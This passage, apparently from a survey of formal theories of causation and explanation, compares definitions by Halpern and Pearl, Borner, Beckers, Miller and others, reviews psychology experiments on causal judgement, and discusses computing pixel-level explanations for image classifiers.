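It is a *potential* explanation if it also satisfies E3, which requires a context in K where φ is true but S = s is not a strong actual cause of it. It is an *actual* explanation if it satisfies E4 instead, which requires S = s to be a strong actual cause of φ in every context in K. The two labels cover every explanation only if φ is true throughout K, as it is in all three cases. A potential explanation is *parsimonious* if it satisfies E5, which requires that no smaller part of it satisfy E1 and E2.

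In the forest example with benzine, the match is not a strong actual cause of the fire in (1,1,1), because SAC3 allows removing both the benzine and the lightning. The match is part of a strong actual cause only together with the benzine. Leaving the benzine out would violate E2, since there is no benzine in (1,0,0). So the match alone is not an explanation, but "a match fell and someone spilled benzine" is a potential explanation. The lightning, which the person already knows about, is an actual explanation.

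The results in the other two cases are also the ones Borner wants. Dryness alone explains nothing to someone who doesn't know which flame there was. The two throws together don't explain the broken bottle, but "Suzy was sober and threw" and "Billy was sober and threw" are each potential explanations.

An explanation can include facts the person already knows, but not irrelevant ones. Only parsimonious explanations have to leave out known facts. Borner imagines asking a ranger about a forest fire. "Lightning struck, and the forest is very dry" is a good answer even for someone who knew that the forest was dry, whereas "Lightning struck, and the owls slept badly last week" is baffling.

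The amendment has a drawback that the three cases don't show. SAC3 varies other variables within one context, so it no longer requires sufficiency across the contexts in K. In Halpern and Pearl's model of paresis, the disposition that turns syphilis into paresis is exogenous. In the context where the patient has both syphilis and the disposition, SAC3 has nothing left to vary, so syphilis is a strong actual cause of the paresis. It satisfies E1 and E2 even if K also contains a context with syphilis, no disposition and no paresis. Scriven would welcome this result, but someone who hears about the syphilis still can't infer the paresis, and making that inference possible was the reason for requiring sufficiency.

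McAreavey and Liu state the amendment using sufficient causes in the 2016 sense, which must produce the effect in every context, so their version rejects syphilis as an explanation. Borner grants that sufficient causes handle the three cases just as well, but avoids them because they create problems when causal relations are probabilistic.

### Explanations first, causes second

Every definition of explanation so far has taken causes as given. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers 2022) works in the opposite direction, from explanations to causes. "XAI" is explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to explain the outputs of machine-learning models. Beckers wants explanations that people can act on.

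In the main example, a bank grants a loan if the applicant's income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000. Savings are 30% of income plus an initial deposit. Someone with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000, scores 250,000 and gets the loan. Suppose the bank tells this person in advance that their income and deposit are enough. They conclude that they don't need their savings, spend 20,000 of them, and are refused with a score of 150,000. The income and deposit guaranteed the loan only if the savings weren't changed by other means, such as spending.

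Beckers therefore defines an explanation as a pair (X = x, N), where N is the set of variables that nobody may interfere with. The pair must satisfy strong sufficiency, a condition from his earlier work that requires X = x to fix the value of every variable in N, including Y, whatever happens outside N.

- Any pair that passes this test is a *sufficient explanation* of Y = y. Wherever X = x is true, it is also an *actual* one.
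- An actual sufficient explanation is *good* if there is no other whose variables are all among those in X and whose protected variables are all in N.
- A *counterfactual explanation* compares two values of X, x and x′, while some actual facts W = w stay in place. X = x and W = w together have to give an actual sufficient explanation of Y = y, and changing x to x′ has to give a sufficient explanation of some other value of Y, with the same N both times.
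- Having x rather than x′ is an *actual cause* of Y = y if X = x belongs to a good sufficient explanation, (X = x ∧ W = w, N), and changing x to x′ there would destroy the strong sufficiency, both along N and along every part of N.

A richer applicant shows how counterfactual explanations and actual causes differ. An applicant with an income of 250,000 and a deposit of 50,000 would have got the loan even with no income, so the income is not a counterfactual explanation of the loan. But an income of 250,000 is enough whatever happens to the deposit, while an income of 200,000 is not, so having 250,000 rather than 200,000 is an actual cause. Knowing this is also useful to someone thinking of taking a job at 200,000 and spending their deposit.

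The comparison with x′ keeps some sufficient facts from counting as causes. If an office fire sets off sprinklers that put it out, the fire is sufficient for the building's survival as long as the sprinklers work. The absence of a fire would have been sufficient even if the sprinklers were broken. So the fire did not cause the building to survive, although it is part of a good sufficient explanation.

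In the wet forest, the good sufficient explanation of the fire is the lightning and the match together, while in the dry forest either one is a good sufficient explanation by itself. The revised definition gives the same explanations relative to all four contexts. Beckers proves that his three notions of sufficiency coincide whenever the input variables don't affect one another, so the fire models can't show why N matters, but the loan example can because income affects savings.

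Beckers also proves that X = x rather than x′ is a good counterfactual explanation, for some W and N, exactly when it is a cause under Halpern's modified definition. He thus treats what Halpern calls causation as one kind of explanation. His own definition of actual causation differs only slightly from his earlier one, in how it handles minimality.

### Why this rather than that?

In *Contrastive explanation*, Miller (2021) observes that people who ask "why φ?" usually mean "why φ rather than ψ?", where ψ, the *foil*, is what they expected. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller holds that the answer should cite a difference between a cause of φ and whatever would have caused ψ. Miller therefore defines a contrastive cause as a pair, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, that meets five conditions.

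- CC1. X = x is part of an actual cause of φ.
- CC2. ψ is false.
- CC3. There is an intervention on some variables after which X = y would be part of an actual cause of ψ.
- CC4. x and y differ for every variable in X.
- CC5. X is maximal, so the pair leaves out no relevant difference.

The example is a program that identifies small animals in pictures. To the program, a bee has six legs, five eyes, four wings and a stinger, while a fly has six legs, five eyes, two wings and no stinger. It answered "bee" rather than "fly" because the animal has four wings and a stinger, whereas a fly would have two wings and no stinger. The six legs helped to cause the answer "bee", but they are not part of this explanation.

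To get from causes to explanations, Miller adapts the four conditions of 2005.

- CE1. φ is true and ψ is false in every context in K.
- CE2. The pair is a contrastive cause in every context in K where X = x is true, except that the underlying causes need not be minimal.
- CE3. X is minimal.
- CE4. The person is unsure whether X = x is true, and also whether X = y would be true after some intervention.

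Miller uses "sufficient cause" in the 2005 sense, in which the cause need not guarantee the effect. Four wings and a stinger, for example, do not guarantee the answer "bee", because the program would answer "unknown" if the animal had eight legs. Miller does prove a sufficiency result for the foil, which is that if all the contrastive causes are combined, changing X from x to y would make ψ true. If this animal had two wings and no stinger, the program would answer "fly". The result holds only in the actual context, where the legs and eyes are already right for a fly. It also requires changing every difference at once, since removing only the stinger gives "unknown".

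Miller treats "why φ here but ψ there?" separately because it compares two actual cases rather than an actual case with an imagined one. The question about the man with paresis and his healthy brother is of this kind. The answer has to cite part of a cause of the paresis in one man and part of a cause of its absence in the other. If the brother also has the disposition, the answer is that one had syphilis and the other didn't. If the brother lacks the disposition, he would have stayed healthy even with syphilis, so his never having had it is not a cause of his health. On this definition, the comparison with a healthy brother supports Scriven only if the brother also had the disposition.

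McAreavey and Liu object that the contrastive definition inherits the faults of the 2005 conditions and makes them worse. They propose two replacements, one using the revised definition and one using Borner's.

### Definitions without causal models

Halpern and Pass keep the structure of Halpern's definitions but remove the equations. All they need is a set of possible states and some account of what would be true if something else were. Lewis's theory is one such account, on which "if A were true, B would be" holds when B is true in the nearest states where A is. A is a cause of B in a state if

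- AC1′. A and B are both true there;
- AC2′. there is some true statement C, from a permitted set, such that if A were false and C still true, B would be false; and
- AC3′. no statement in the permitted set that is weaker than A also satisfies AC2′.

C serves the same purpose as the variables that the modified definition holds at their actual values. For Suzy's throw, C is the event that Billy's rock didn't hit (BH = 0). Halpern and Pass prove that the two definitions agree in causal models if the permitted set contains only conjunctions of events such as BH = 0.

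A and B can now be any statements, including disjunctions and statements about beliefs. In the dry forest with both flames, "lightning struck or a match fell" is a cause of the fire, because if it had been false there would have been no fire.

The permitted set has to be small. If C could be "A is true or B is false", every fact would cause every other, because this C is true whenever A is, and if A were false, C could stay true only if B were false. In the rock-throwing model, even permitting "Suzy's rock didn't hit or Billy's didn't" would wrongly make Billy's throw a cause.

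Disjunctions are also a problem for AC3′. If the permitted set contains only conjunctions, "lightning struck or someone sneezed" counts as a cause of the wet forest's fire, because no weaker statement in the set satisfies AC2′. If the set also contains that disjunction, the lightning alone is no longer a cause, because the disjunction is weaker and also satisfies AC2′. Halpern and Pass say they are still working out how the choice of set affects the definition.

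Their framework also removes the built-in separation between structural contingencies and contexts. The nearest state in which Billy doesn't throw might be one where neither child felt like throwing. The bottle would then have survived, so Billy's throw counts as a cause. An intervention in a causal model, by contrast, never changes the causes of the variable it sets. Including the actual context in C restores the separation.

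The clauses for explanation change little. EX1(b), EX3 and EX4 carry over directly, with statements A and B in place of X = x and φ, and states in place of contexts. The other two need new wording:

- EX1(a)′. In every state in K where A and B are both true, A shares some nontrivial consequence with a cause of B.
- EX2′. No statement weaker than A satisfies both EX1(a)′ and the new version of EX1(b).

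The abstract version therefore keeps the central demand of the revised definition, which is sufficiency throughout K.

Halpern and Pearl banned disjunctive explanations partly because they could find no suitable version of minimality. EX2′ is a minimality condition that applies to them, but it favours the weakest disjunctions. In the dry forest with a campfire, if the permitted set contains disjunctions of the three flames, EX2′ rules out "lightning or a match" in favour of "lightning, a match or a campfire", which the person could already infer from the fire.

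### Where sufficiency belongs

The four accounts put sufficiency in different places.

| Account | Must a cause be sufficient? | Must an explanation be sufficient? | What the requirement covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borner | No | Yes, counting what the person already knows | Settings of variables off the active paths, in one context |
| Beckers | No, but it must be part of something sufficient | Yes | Every context, and every setting of the variables outside N |
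| Miller | No | No | Nothing for φ; for ψ, the actual context |
| Halpern and Pass | No | Yes | The states in K |

Borner, like Halpern and Pass, uses sufficiency in defining explanation. Beckers uses it in defining both explanation and causation, and Miller uses it in defining neither. None of them requires a cause to be sufficient by itself.

The loan example shows why the last column matters. If someone is unsure only about incomes and deposits, an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 satisfy EX1(b), because no context in K represents spending the savings. An applicant who then spends them can fairly complain. Halpern could answer that a modeller who expects people to spend their savings should include a variable for it, so that K contains contexts where they do. That would work, but only if the modeller foresees the interference, whereas N specifies what the applicant should leave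 alone. Beckers, however, has nothing like K, so his definition gives the same answer to someone who already knows about the match in the wet forest as to someone who knows nothing. K matters more for a question about a past fire, because nobody can interfere with the fire now. An applicant who is about to act on the bank's answer needs N as well.

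## What causal claims and explanations tell a listener

Someone who knows every relevant fact about an event still has to decide which of them to mention, and the right choice depends on who is asking. Take a server that runs on mains electricity, with a generator as backup. It fails if there is a power cut (P = 1) while the generator is down (G = 1), or if someone shuts it off (S = 1):

F = max(min(P, G), S)

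One night there is a power cut while the generator is down. Nobody touches the switch, and the server fails. Two colleagues, Mia and Tom, ask why. Both know how the server works, but only Mia knows that the generator was down.

"There was a power cut" explains the failure to Mia. Her K contains only contexts with G = 1, and in all of them a power cut would stop the server. Tom's K also includes contexts in which the generator works and nobody shuts the server off, and in those a power cut would not stop it. The power cut alone therefore fails EX1(b) for him, and he needs to hear about the generator as well. "The power cut caused the failure" is equally true whether said to Tom or Mia, because without the power cut the server would have kept running, whatever either of them knew.

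The causal claim still tells Tom more than the bare fact. Suppose the three events are independent, with a probability of 0.1 that the power is cut, 0.1 that the generator is down and 0.05 that someone shuts the server off.

| What Tom hears | Chance of a failure, if he had no news of it | Chance that the generator was down, given the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| "There was a power cut" | 0.145 | 0.69 |
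| "There was a power cut and the generator was down" | 1 | 1 |
| "The power cut caused the failure" | 1 (part of the claim) | 1 |

The power cut alone gives Tom little reason to expect the server to fail. If he also knows that the server failed, he can be 69% sure that the generator was down, with a 31% chance that it was working and someone shut the server off. If he is then told that the power cut *caused* the failure, he can be certain that the generator was down, even if no one mentions it, because a power cut doesn't cause a failure while the generator works.

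### Three objections to the 2005 clauses

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, by Jacqueline Harding, Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard, starts from inferences like Tom's. They argue that three conditions in Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition of explanation, EX2, EX3 and EX4, ought to follow from how people talk to each other rather than be part of the definition.

EX2 requires the candidate to be a cause in every context in K where it is true. Harding and her co-authors first test this on a version of the Victoria's tan example. Alice comes back tanned, and when Bob asks why, she says "I was just in Rome!" Bob can infer that it was sunny there, but her answer, like Victoria's holiday, is only a partial explanation.

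The objection is stronger when the listener knows all the facts but is unsure how they are connected. Suppose a house catches fire. Bob knows that the roof was thatched (R = 1) and that there had been a drought (D = 1), but he knows little about fires. He considers four models possible: the fire depended on the thatch alone, depended on the drought alone, needed both, or needed at least one of them. In fact it depended on the thatch alone. "Because the roof was thatched" seems to be the only right answer, but it fails EX2, because the thatch is not a cause in one of Bob's four models. Harding and colleagues conclude that Halpern and Pearl have to cite the thatch and the drought together. But even the pair fails EX4, because Bob already knows both facts.

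They argue against EX3, the minimality condition, with an example about stolen milk. Bob finds his carton emptier than he left it and knows that Charlie, Dana or both must have drunk from it. He asks Alice, who isn't a suspect because she is lactose-intolerant. Charlie and Dana both did it, and Alice knows that Bob wants to speak to whoever was responsible, so she should name both. EX3 doesn't allow this because either name alone already satisfies EX2, just as either flame alone explains a fire in the dry forest.

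They argue against EX4, which excludes what the listener already knows, with an example in which Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause, but he also forgot Charlie's birthday the week before and wonders whether the lateness alone would have made Charlie cross. When Charlie leaves the room, Bob asks Alice why he is cross, and she says "because you were late". Bob already knew that his lateness was a cause, but the answer still helps him, because Alice would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered. The example also defeats a weaker version of EX4 that would require only that the listener not already know the cited fact to be a cause.

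### Speakers who think about listeners

Harding and colleagues keep the 2005 definition's assumption that the listener knows the explanandum is true, and its rule that "because X = x" is true in a context when X = x is an actual cause of the explanandum there. They leave open which definition of actual cause to use, as long as it counts each of several overdetermining events as a cause. For everything else they use the *rational speech acts* framework, a mathematical version of the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that speakers try to be helpful and listeners interpret them on that assumption.

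It begins with an imaginary *literal listener*, who assigns a prior probability to each pair of a model and a context in K. On hearing a message m, this listener discards the pairs in which m is false and rescales the rest:

P₀(M, u | m) ∝ Prior(M, u) if m is true in (M, u), and 0 otherwise.

Tom did this in the last row of the table.

The *pragmatic speaker* knows which pair is the actual one. She also knows, or guesses, what decision the listener faces, and she works out what the literal listener would do after each message. Let U(m, M, u) be the reward he would get. She then chooses a message with probability

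P_S(m | M, u) ∝ exp(β[U(m, M, u) − Cost(m)]),

where the cost covers the effort of producing and understanding m, and a larger β means that she picks the best message more reliably.

Finally, a *pragmatic listener* asks why the speaker chose this message and not another:

P_L(M, u | m) ∝ Prior(M, u) · P_S(m | M, u).

An explanation is good to the extent that the pragmatic listener does better with it than without it.

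Bob's lateness shows why the last step matters. Suppose he gains 1 for apologising for the right things and loses 1 otherwise, and at first thinks the birthday is as likely to have mattered as not. "Because you were late" is true either way, so a literal listener still can't tell whether the birthday mattered, and his expected reward is 0. A pragmatic listener reasons that Alice would have cited the birthday if it had mattered, so he apologises only for being late and gains 1.

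Two equally informative messages can still differ in usefulness. If the fire needed both the thatch and the drought, citing either one rules out one of Bob's four models. But if Bob is deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof, only the answer about thatch helps him. In the milk case, naming both culprits is more useful than naming one, and a speaker would shorten the answer only if the effort of saying more outweighed the benefit, so minimality becomes a matter of degree.

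The philosopher N. R. Hanson observed that a doctor might attribute a road death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to faulty brakes and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. Bas van Fraassen used the passage to argue that explanations have no single relation to the facts they explain. Harding and colleagues reply that the four experts cite different parts of one causal model because their audiences have different decisions to make.

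### A game for listeners with unknown goals

Speakers often don't know what the listener wants to do, and Harding and colleagues propose the *manipulation game* for these cases. The listener chooses one variable, and then a context is drawn at random according to the model's probabilities. The listener wins a point if some intervention on that variable would change whether the explanandum is true.

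Suppose that thatch is rare, with a probability of 0.1, that drought has a probability of 0.6, and that the two are independent. These are Bob's chances of winning:

| Bob intervenes on | Thatch alone matters | Drought alone matters | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The roof | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The drought | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the fire needs both conditions, changing the roof makes a difference only when there is a drought, which has a probability of 0.6. If either is enough, changing the roof makes a difference only when there is no drought, so the probability is 0.4.

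Bob at first thinks the four models are equally likely. If he hears "because the roof was thatched" and takes it literally, he drops the model in which only the drought matters. His average chance over the other three is then (1 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3 = 0.67 for the roof and (0 + 0.1 + 0.9)/3 = 0.33 for the drought, so he chooses the roof. If he hears "because of the drought" instead, the same arithmetic leads him to choose the drought.

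Alice can therefore influence his choice. If the fire needed both conditions, she should cite the thatch, which gives him a 0.6 chance of winning instead of 0.1. If either condition was enough, she should cite the drought, which gives him a 0.9 chance instead of 0.4. Without an explanation, the two choices look equally good to him, and if both conditions were needed, choosing at random would win with probability 0.35. Citing the thatch then has a goodness of 0.6 − 0.35 = 0.25. A pragmatic listener who hears this answer can also rule out the model in which either condition was enough, because Alice would then have cited the drought.

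The account predicts that speakers will cite the rarer of two conditions when an event needed both, and the more common one when either alone would have been enough, even though this pattern isn't built into the definition of explanation.

The server example shows a gap in the game. The game's rewards depend on the model and its probabilities but not on what happened on a particular occasion. Tom already knows the model, so his best move is the same before and after he hears about the power cut, and every answer to his question has a goodness of 0. Ranking the answers requires giving him a decision that depends on that night's events, such as whether to send for a generator mechanic. The communication-first account must therefore specify both what the listener knows, as Halpern and Pearl do, and what the listener is trying to decide.

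### What Halpern and Pearl can reply

Their best reply is that the demand for sufficiency applies to what a listener ends up knowing, and Tom ends up knowing both facts even if he hears only "because there was a power cut". They can reply the same way to the objection that listeners can fill in what an answer leaves out.

Tom can infer from "because there was a power cut" that the generator was down only if he knows the equation and trusts the speaker to know that the power cut was a cause. If the speaker is a caretaker who saw the lights go out and guessed the cause, Tom's conclusion about the generator is no more reliable than that guess. "There was a power cut and the generator was down" avoids this problem because Tom could check each fact separately.

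The thatched roof example requires Halpern and Pearl's general definition, which lets an explanation include causal information, here that thatch makes a difference to whether a house catches fire. This information rules out the model in which only the drought matters, and in the other three models the thatch is a cause. The only remaining obstacle is EX4, and the change that helped Mr. Johansson's friend also helps Bob. Harding and colleagues object that the causal information need not have anything to do with the explanandum. This seems too harsh, since minimality also applies to the causal information and so excludes whatever the explanation doesn't need.

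The lateness example is harder. EX4 is optional in the revised definition, so "you were late" counts as an explanation, though a trivial one. But the answer was useful because Alice left out the birthday, and what she said is consistent with both of Bob's models. No condition on the cited facts and K can capture that usefulness, because it depends on an assumption about how Alice chooses her words.

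In the milk example, Halpern and Pearl can reply that one name does explain why the milk is gone, and that Bob really wants to know who took it. This is fair, but their account then relies on the choice of question where the rival account relies on the listener's decision. Harding and colleagues also point to psychological research in which people often prefer explanations that cite more mechanisms, a preference that a strict minimality condition gives no reason to expect.

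### What people infer from "because"

Psychologists have tested some of these inferences directly. Suppose Suzy needs to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. You know she is good at one and poor at the other, but you have forgotten which. She says she got in because she passed anatomy. Most people would guess that anatomy was her weak subject, although she hasn't said so.

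In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg tested this kind of guess with 154 participants, after excluding 56 who failed comprehension or attention checks. Some participants watched animated billiard balls. Balls A and B each had to get past a barrier before they could knock ball E through a gate. One barrier let balls through 80% of the time and the other 20%. In the conjunctive version, E needed a push from both balls, and in the disjunctive version one was enough. Other participants saw an office with a motion detector. The boss had told one employee to come in at nine and the other to stay away, but both came in and the alarm went off. Depending on the version, setting off the alarm took either two people or only one.

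Participants first chose which of two events better explained the outcome. When both events were necessary (the conjunctive version), 89% cited the abnormal one, such as the ball that was unlikely to get through or the employee who had disobeyed. When either was enough (the disjunctive version), only 32% did. Participants then saw a case without being told which event was abnormal and read the explanation that someone else had chosen. They used a slider to show which situation they thought that person had seen, from 0 (the cited event was certainly normal) to 100 (certainly abnormal). The average was 85 in the conjunctive version and 41 in the disjunctive one, where the inference was much weaker. Participants also tended to read the explanation as if the other person shared their own preferences.

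In a second experiment, Kirfel and colleagues reversed the task. People who knew which event was abnormal could infer from the explanation whether the outcome required both events or only one.

These experiments test explanation, since participants chose and interpreted sentences with "because". They support the communication-first account's claim about what a short answer can convey, but they don't test whether a listener needs a sufficient set of facts. Participants knew that both balls had got through and that both employees had come in, so they already had all the particular facts. Each of the two options also named only one event, so nobody could choose the pair as the explanation.

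A more recent experiment, reported in *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025), comes closer to Tom's situation. Its 284 participants explained events when they couldn't observe all the causes. They inferred the hidden causes from the evidence and showed the usual patterns in which causes they picked out, although their preferences also departed from predictions in important ways. This experiment also tested explanation, but it tested how people explain events rather than what a listener needs to be told.

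### Do people expect causes to be stable too?

If explanations have to work across many contexts and causes need to work in only one, people should care more about stability when they judge explanations than when they judge causes. Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships*, expected to find this difference but did not.

In the first of their three experiments, 182 participants played scientists on an alien planet. One task was to find out whether eating a plant called yona gives lizard-like animals sore antennas. Across all the animals, yonas raised the frequency of sore antennas by about 40 percentage points. Participants then saw separate results for animals that had drunk salty water and animals that had drunk fresh water. In the stable version, yonas had about the same effect in both groups. In the unstable version, they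 raised the frequency by more than 80 points with salty water and had almost no effect with fresh water.

Participants agreed much less with the claims in the unstable version. It made no significant difference whether the sentence was causal ("eating yonas caused Timmy's antennas to become sore") or explanatory ("Timmy's antennas became sore because he ate yonas"), or whether it was about Timmy or the species. A second experiment, with 393 participants, varied the share of cases with the favourable kind of water from 30% to 70%. Participants still preferred stable relationships, so they weren't simply counting how many animals the claim applied to.

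This result blurs the distinction between causes and explanations. Participants agreed less with the claim that yonas caused Timmy's soreness when the relationship was unstable, although the claim was roughly as likely to be true in both versions. Yonas had about the same effect across the whole sample in each version. If yonas never protect against soreness, then the proportion of sore yona-eaters who would have been fine without yonas is also about the same. Participants didn't know which water Timmy had drunk, but that uncertainty therefore doesn't explain why they agreed less in the unstable version.

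Another possible explanation is that participants followed conversational norms and marked down a speaker who should have mentioned the water. The third experiment suggests that this isn't the full explanation. Its 201 participants read that a vitamin, folate, doubled average bone density, either in everyone or only in people with one of two equally common gene variants. Those who read the second, unstable version agreed less that folate increases bone density. They were also less inclined to take it, although they didn't know their own variant and the expected benefit was the same. That decision didn't involve judging a speaker who had left something out. The experiment provides no evidence about explanations, because it asked only about causal claims. Children may develop the same preference for stable causes gradually. In *It Depends*, Vasilyeva, Murphy and colleagues studied 141 children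 aged four to seven and found that their reliance on stable causes changed with age, both when they explained observations and when they designed interventions.

*Invariance and Causation by Absence* (2021) gives a reason to expect causal judgements to behave like this. If people judge actual causes in order to find relationships they can reuse elsewhere, they should favour ones that still hold when circumstances change. If they are looking for good places to intervene, it matters more whether an event was abnormal.

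### When the background is known

Halpern and Pearl's causal question is about a single known context, but part of the context in Timmy's case was unknown. In *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation*, Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues (2020) told participants the background. They ran four experiments on causal judgement or responsibility and did not ask for an explanation in any of them.

In the first, 102 participants watched someone throw a dart. A better throw earned more dice, and the player won if the dice totaled at least six. Even when the total was exactly six each time, participants judged the player more of a cause of the win, and more responsible for it, if the throw had earned three dice rather than one. But three dice also make a win far more likely (206 chances in 216, against 1 in 6), so the result might not be due to stability itself.

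The later experiments separated the two. Footballers who curved free kicks around the defensive wall got more credit for a goal than those who shot straight at the wall and relied on a gap, even when both kinds of player scored equally often. The difference was not statistically significant in one of the three versions of this experiment, which had only 20 participants.

The fourth experiment is the most useful for comparing causes with explanations. Sixty students read about candidates for a job at Google, whose entrance exam would be on either algorithms or cryptography. Someone who studied both topics for three days would have a 50% chance of passing, whichever came up. Someone who spent the three days on one topic would have a 70% chance if it came up and a 30% chance if it didn't. The exam was on cryptography. Half of the students rated how responsible each candidate was for passing,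 and the other half rated how much the candidate's studying had caused the result.

Among candidates who passed, those who had studied both topics were rated more responsible for the result than those who had studied only cryptography, but less of a cause of it (64 versus 76 out of 100). Grinfeld and colleagues suggest that people judge responsibility from the candidate's point of view before the exam, when either topic could still come up, but judge causes by what actually happened.

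This result supports Halpern and Pearl. Once participants knew which topic had come up, they did not treat a strategy as less of a cause if it would have done worse on the other topic. The range of possibilities did affect their judgments of responsibility, and the relevant possibilities were those the candidate couldn't rule out, much as K contains those a listener can't rule out. But this is only one experiment, with 30 students in each group, and it measures *how much* of a cause something was, while the definitions only determine whether it was a cause.

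Sufficiency enters into such graded judgements in another way. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) proposes a measure that combines how necessary and how sufficient a cause was, weighted by how normal the event was. In the dry forest with both flames, neither was necessary, so the strength of each comes from its sufficiency, which counts for more if the event is normal. The measure therefore predicts that people will see an abnormal event as less of a cause in such cases. Icard and colleagues call this effect "abnormal deflation" and found it in two studies of causal judgement.

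People's use of "cause" also departs from the structural definition in simpler ways. *Following the FAD* reports that ordinary people's judgements about several variations on a simple scenario don't match Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition of cause or two later theories that add considerations of normality. So speakers don't reliably follow the sharp line that the definitions draw between causes and explanations. When someone says that X caused Y, many listeners will take them to suggest that X tends to bring Y about.

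### What a careful speaker makes explicit

The most common risk is that a listener takes a true causal claim to mean that the cause is enough by itself to produce the effect. If Tom's manager hears that the power cut caused the failure and doesn't know about the generator, she may conclude that every power cut will bring the server down. A slightly longer statement prevents this: "The power cut stopped the server because the generator was already down."

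Stating the condition in general terms also helps. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, distinguish two virtues that are both called stability. A claim has *breadth* if it holds in many circumstances, and it gives *guidance* if it lets people tell when it will hold. "Power cuts stop the server when the generator is down" has little breadth, because generators are seldom down, but it gives good guidance, because the manager now knows when a power cut will stop the server.

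Naming only one cause can mislead a listener about which cause was unusual. Suppose power cuts happen every month, but the generator had never failed before. A listener who knows that the outcome required both a power cut and a generator failure, but hears only about the power cut, will probably infer that the power cut was the unusual event, as participants did with the billiard balls. The speaker can avoid this by citing the generator failure or, if there is a reason to mention the power cut instead, by adding that power cuts are routine.

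Listeners also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. Bob was right to draw a conclusion from Alice's silence about the birthday, because she knew why Charlie was cross. An engineer who hasn't checked whether anyone shut the server off doesn't have that kind of knowledge, and writing "we haven't ruled out a manual shutdown" stops readers from assuming that someone has ruled it out.

Giving both facts is safer in a written incident report, because its readers will include people like Mia and people like Tom, and they can't ask what happened to the generator as Tom could in conversation. Readers like Mia will get one clause they don't need.

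## Computing explanations, and which contexts programs check

The server model has only eight contexts, so a person can check them all by hand. A model with thirty independent yes-or-no facts instead of three would have more than a billion. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image-labelling programs, has 50,176 pixels. If each pixel can be visible or covered, the number of combinations has over 15,000 digits. No program can try them all, so software that explains other systems' outputs can check only some of them.

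### How hard the search is

Complexity theory studies when there is a faster method than listing every case. A yes-or-no question is in the class P if some method answers it in *polynomial time*, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. It is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that one can check in polynomial time, and in co-NP if every "no" has one. A question is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. No polynomial-time method is known for any question that is complete for NP or co-NP.

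Deciding whether a single event is an actual cause under the modified definition is NP-complete. A witness is a short proof of a "yes" answer, since anyone can carry out the intervention and see whether the effect disappears. If the candidate has several parts, AC3 also requires that no smaller part be a cause. This is a co-NP requirement, because a short proof can show that it fails. The class Dᴾ contains questions that combine an NP requirement with a co-NP one, and *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) cites Halpern's proof that the general question is complete for Dᴾ.

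Halpern and Pearl's original definitions are harder to apply. Eiter and Lukasiewicz showed that deciding whether something is a cause is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ, and that deciding whether an explanation exists is complete for Σ₃ᴾ. Questions in Σ₂ᴾ have the form "is there something such that, for everything else, a condition holds?" AC2 has this form because it requires a witness under which the effect still holds however other variables are returned to their actual values. Σ₃ᴾ adds a third layer, which can come from minimality. Finding an explanation means finding a candidate such that, for every smaller part and every witness for that part, some way of resetting the other variables makes that witness fail.

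Eiter and Lukasiewicz also found restricted models in which polynomial time is enough. In a *causal tree*, only one path leads from the candidate to the effect, and each variable has a limited number of values and of direct influences. A program can then work backwards from the effect one step at a time, without trying settings of the whole model. Both fire models are trees, since each flame affects the fire directly. In a *layered* model, arrows run only from one layer to the next, and each layer has a limited number of variables. The railway with two track variables is layered, but the rock-throwing model is not layered because Suzy's hit affects the bottle both directly and through Billy's hit.

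The same restrictions allow a program to compute explanations, partial explanations and explanatory power in polynomial time. But K is part of the input, so the time still grows with the number of contexts in K. If K contains every combination of thirty independent facts, the program must check about a billion contexts, even if the model is simple.

### Pixels as variables

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image and outputs a label such as "ladybug". Chockler and Halpern treat it as a causal model with one endogenous variable for each pixel and one for the label. The context sets the pixels, which don't affect one another, and the pixels determine the label, so each context corresponds to an image. To explain the label of one photograph, they let K contain the photograph and every partly covered version of it. An explanation is then a minimal set of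 pixels that guarantees the label whichever other pixels are covered.

With this K, EX1(a) holds automatically, provided that some covering changes the label. Suppose we start with an image in K that shows the explanation's pixels and cover a minimal set of pixels that changes its label. At least one of them must belong to the explanation, because otherwise the explanation's pixels would all still be visible and would guarantee the original label. The pixels in this set are together an actual cause of the label, so the explanation contains part of a cause. Chockler and Halpern conclude that one can drop EX1(a) in such models.

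However, the argument works only if K contains the covered image, and for a smaller K the shortcut can fail. In the wet forest with a campfire, suppose K contains only (1,0,1), where lightning strikes and a campfire burns the forest, and (0,1,0), where a match falls and nothing burns. After L←1, the forest burns in both contexts, so the lightning satisfies EX1(b). Without the lightning, there is no fire in (0,1,0). But only the campfire caused the fire in (1,0,1), so the lightning fails EX1(a), and dropping that clause would wrongly make the lightning an explanation.

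Partial explanations need the clause too. Chockler and Halpern give an example, which they admit is contrived, where a label depends on one special pixel only when none of the other pixels is 0. With twenty other pixels, setting the special pixel to 0 results in the label with probability 0.9, but among the images where the special pixel is 0 and the label is present, that setting is part of a cause in only one of 524,288.

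Under EX1(a), an explanation needs to include only part of a cause. Mothilal and colleagues, whose 2021 work Chockler and Halpern build on, required an explanation to include a whole cause. Suppose a cat's ears and nose are enough for the label "cat", and so are its tail and hind paws, or its front paws and fur. Under the stricter requirement, only all six features together explain the label.

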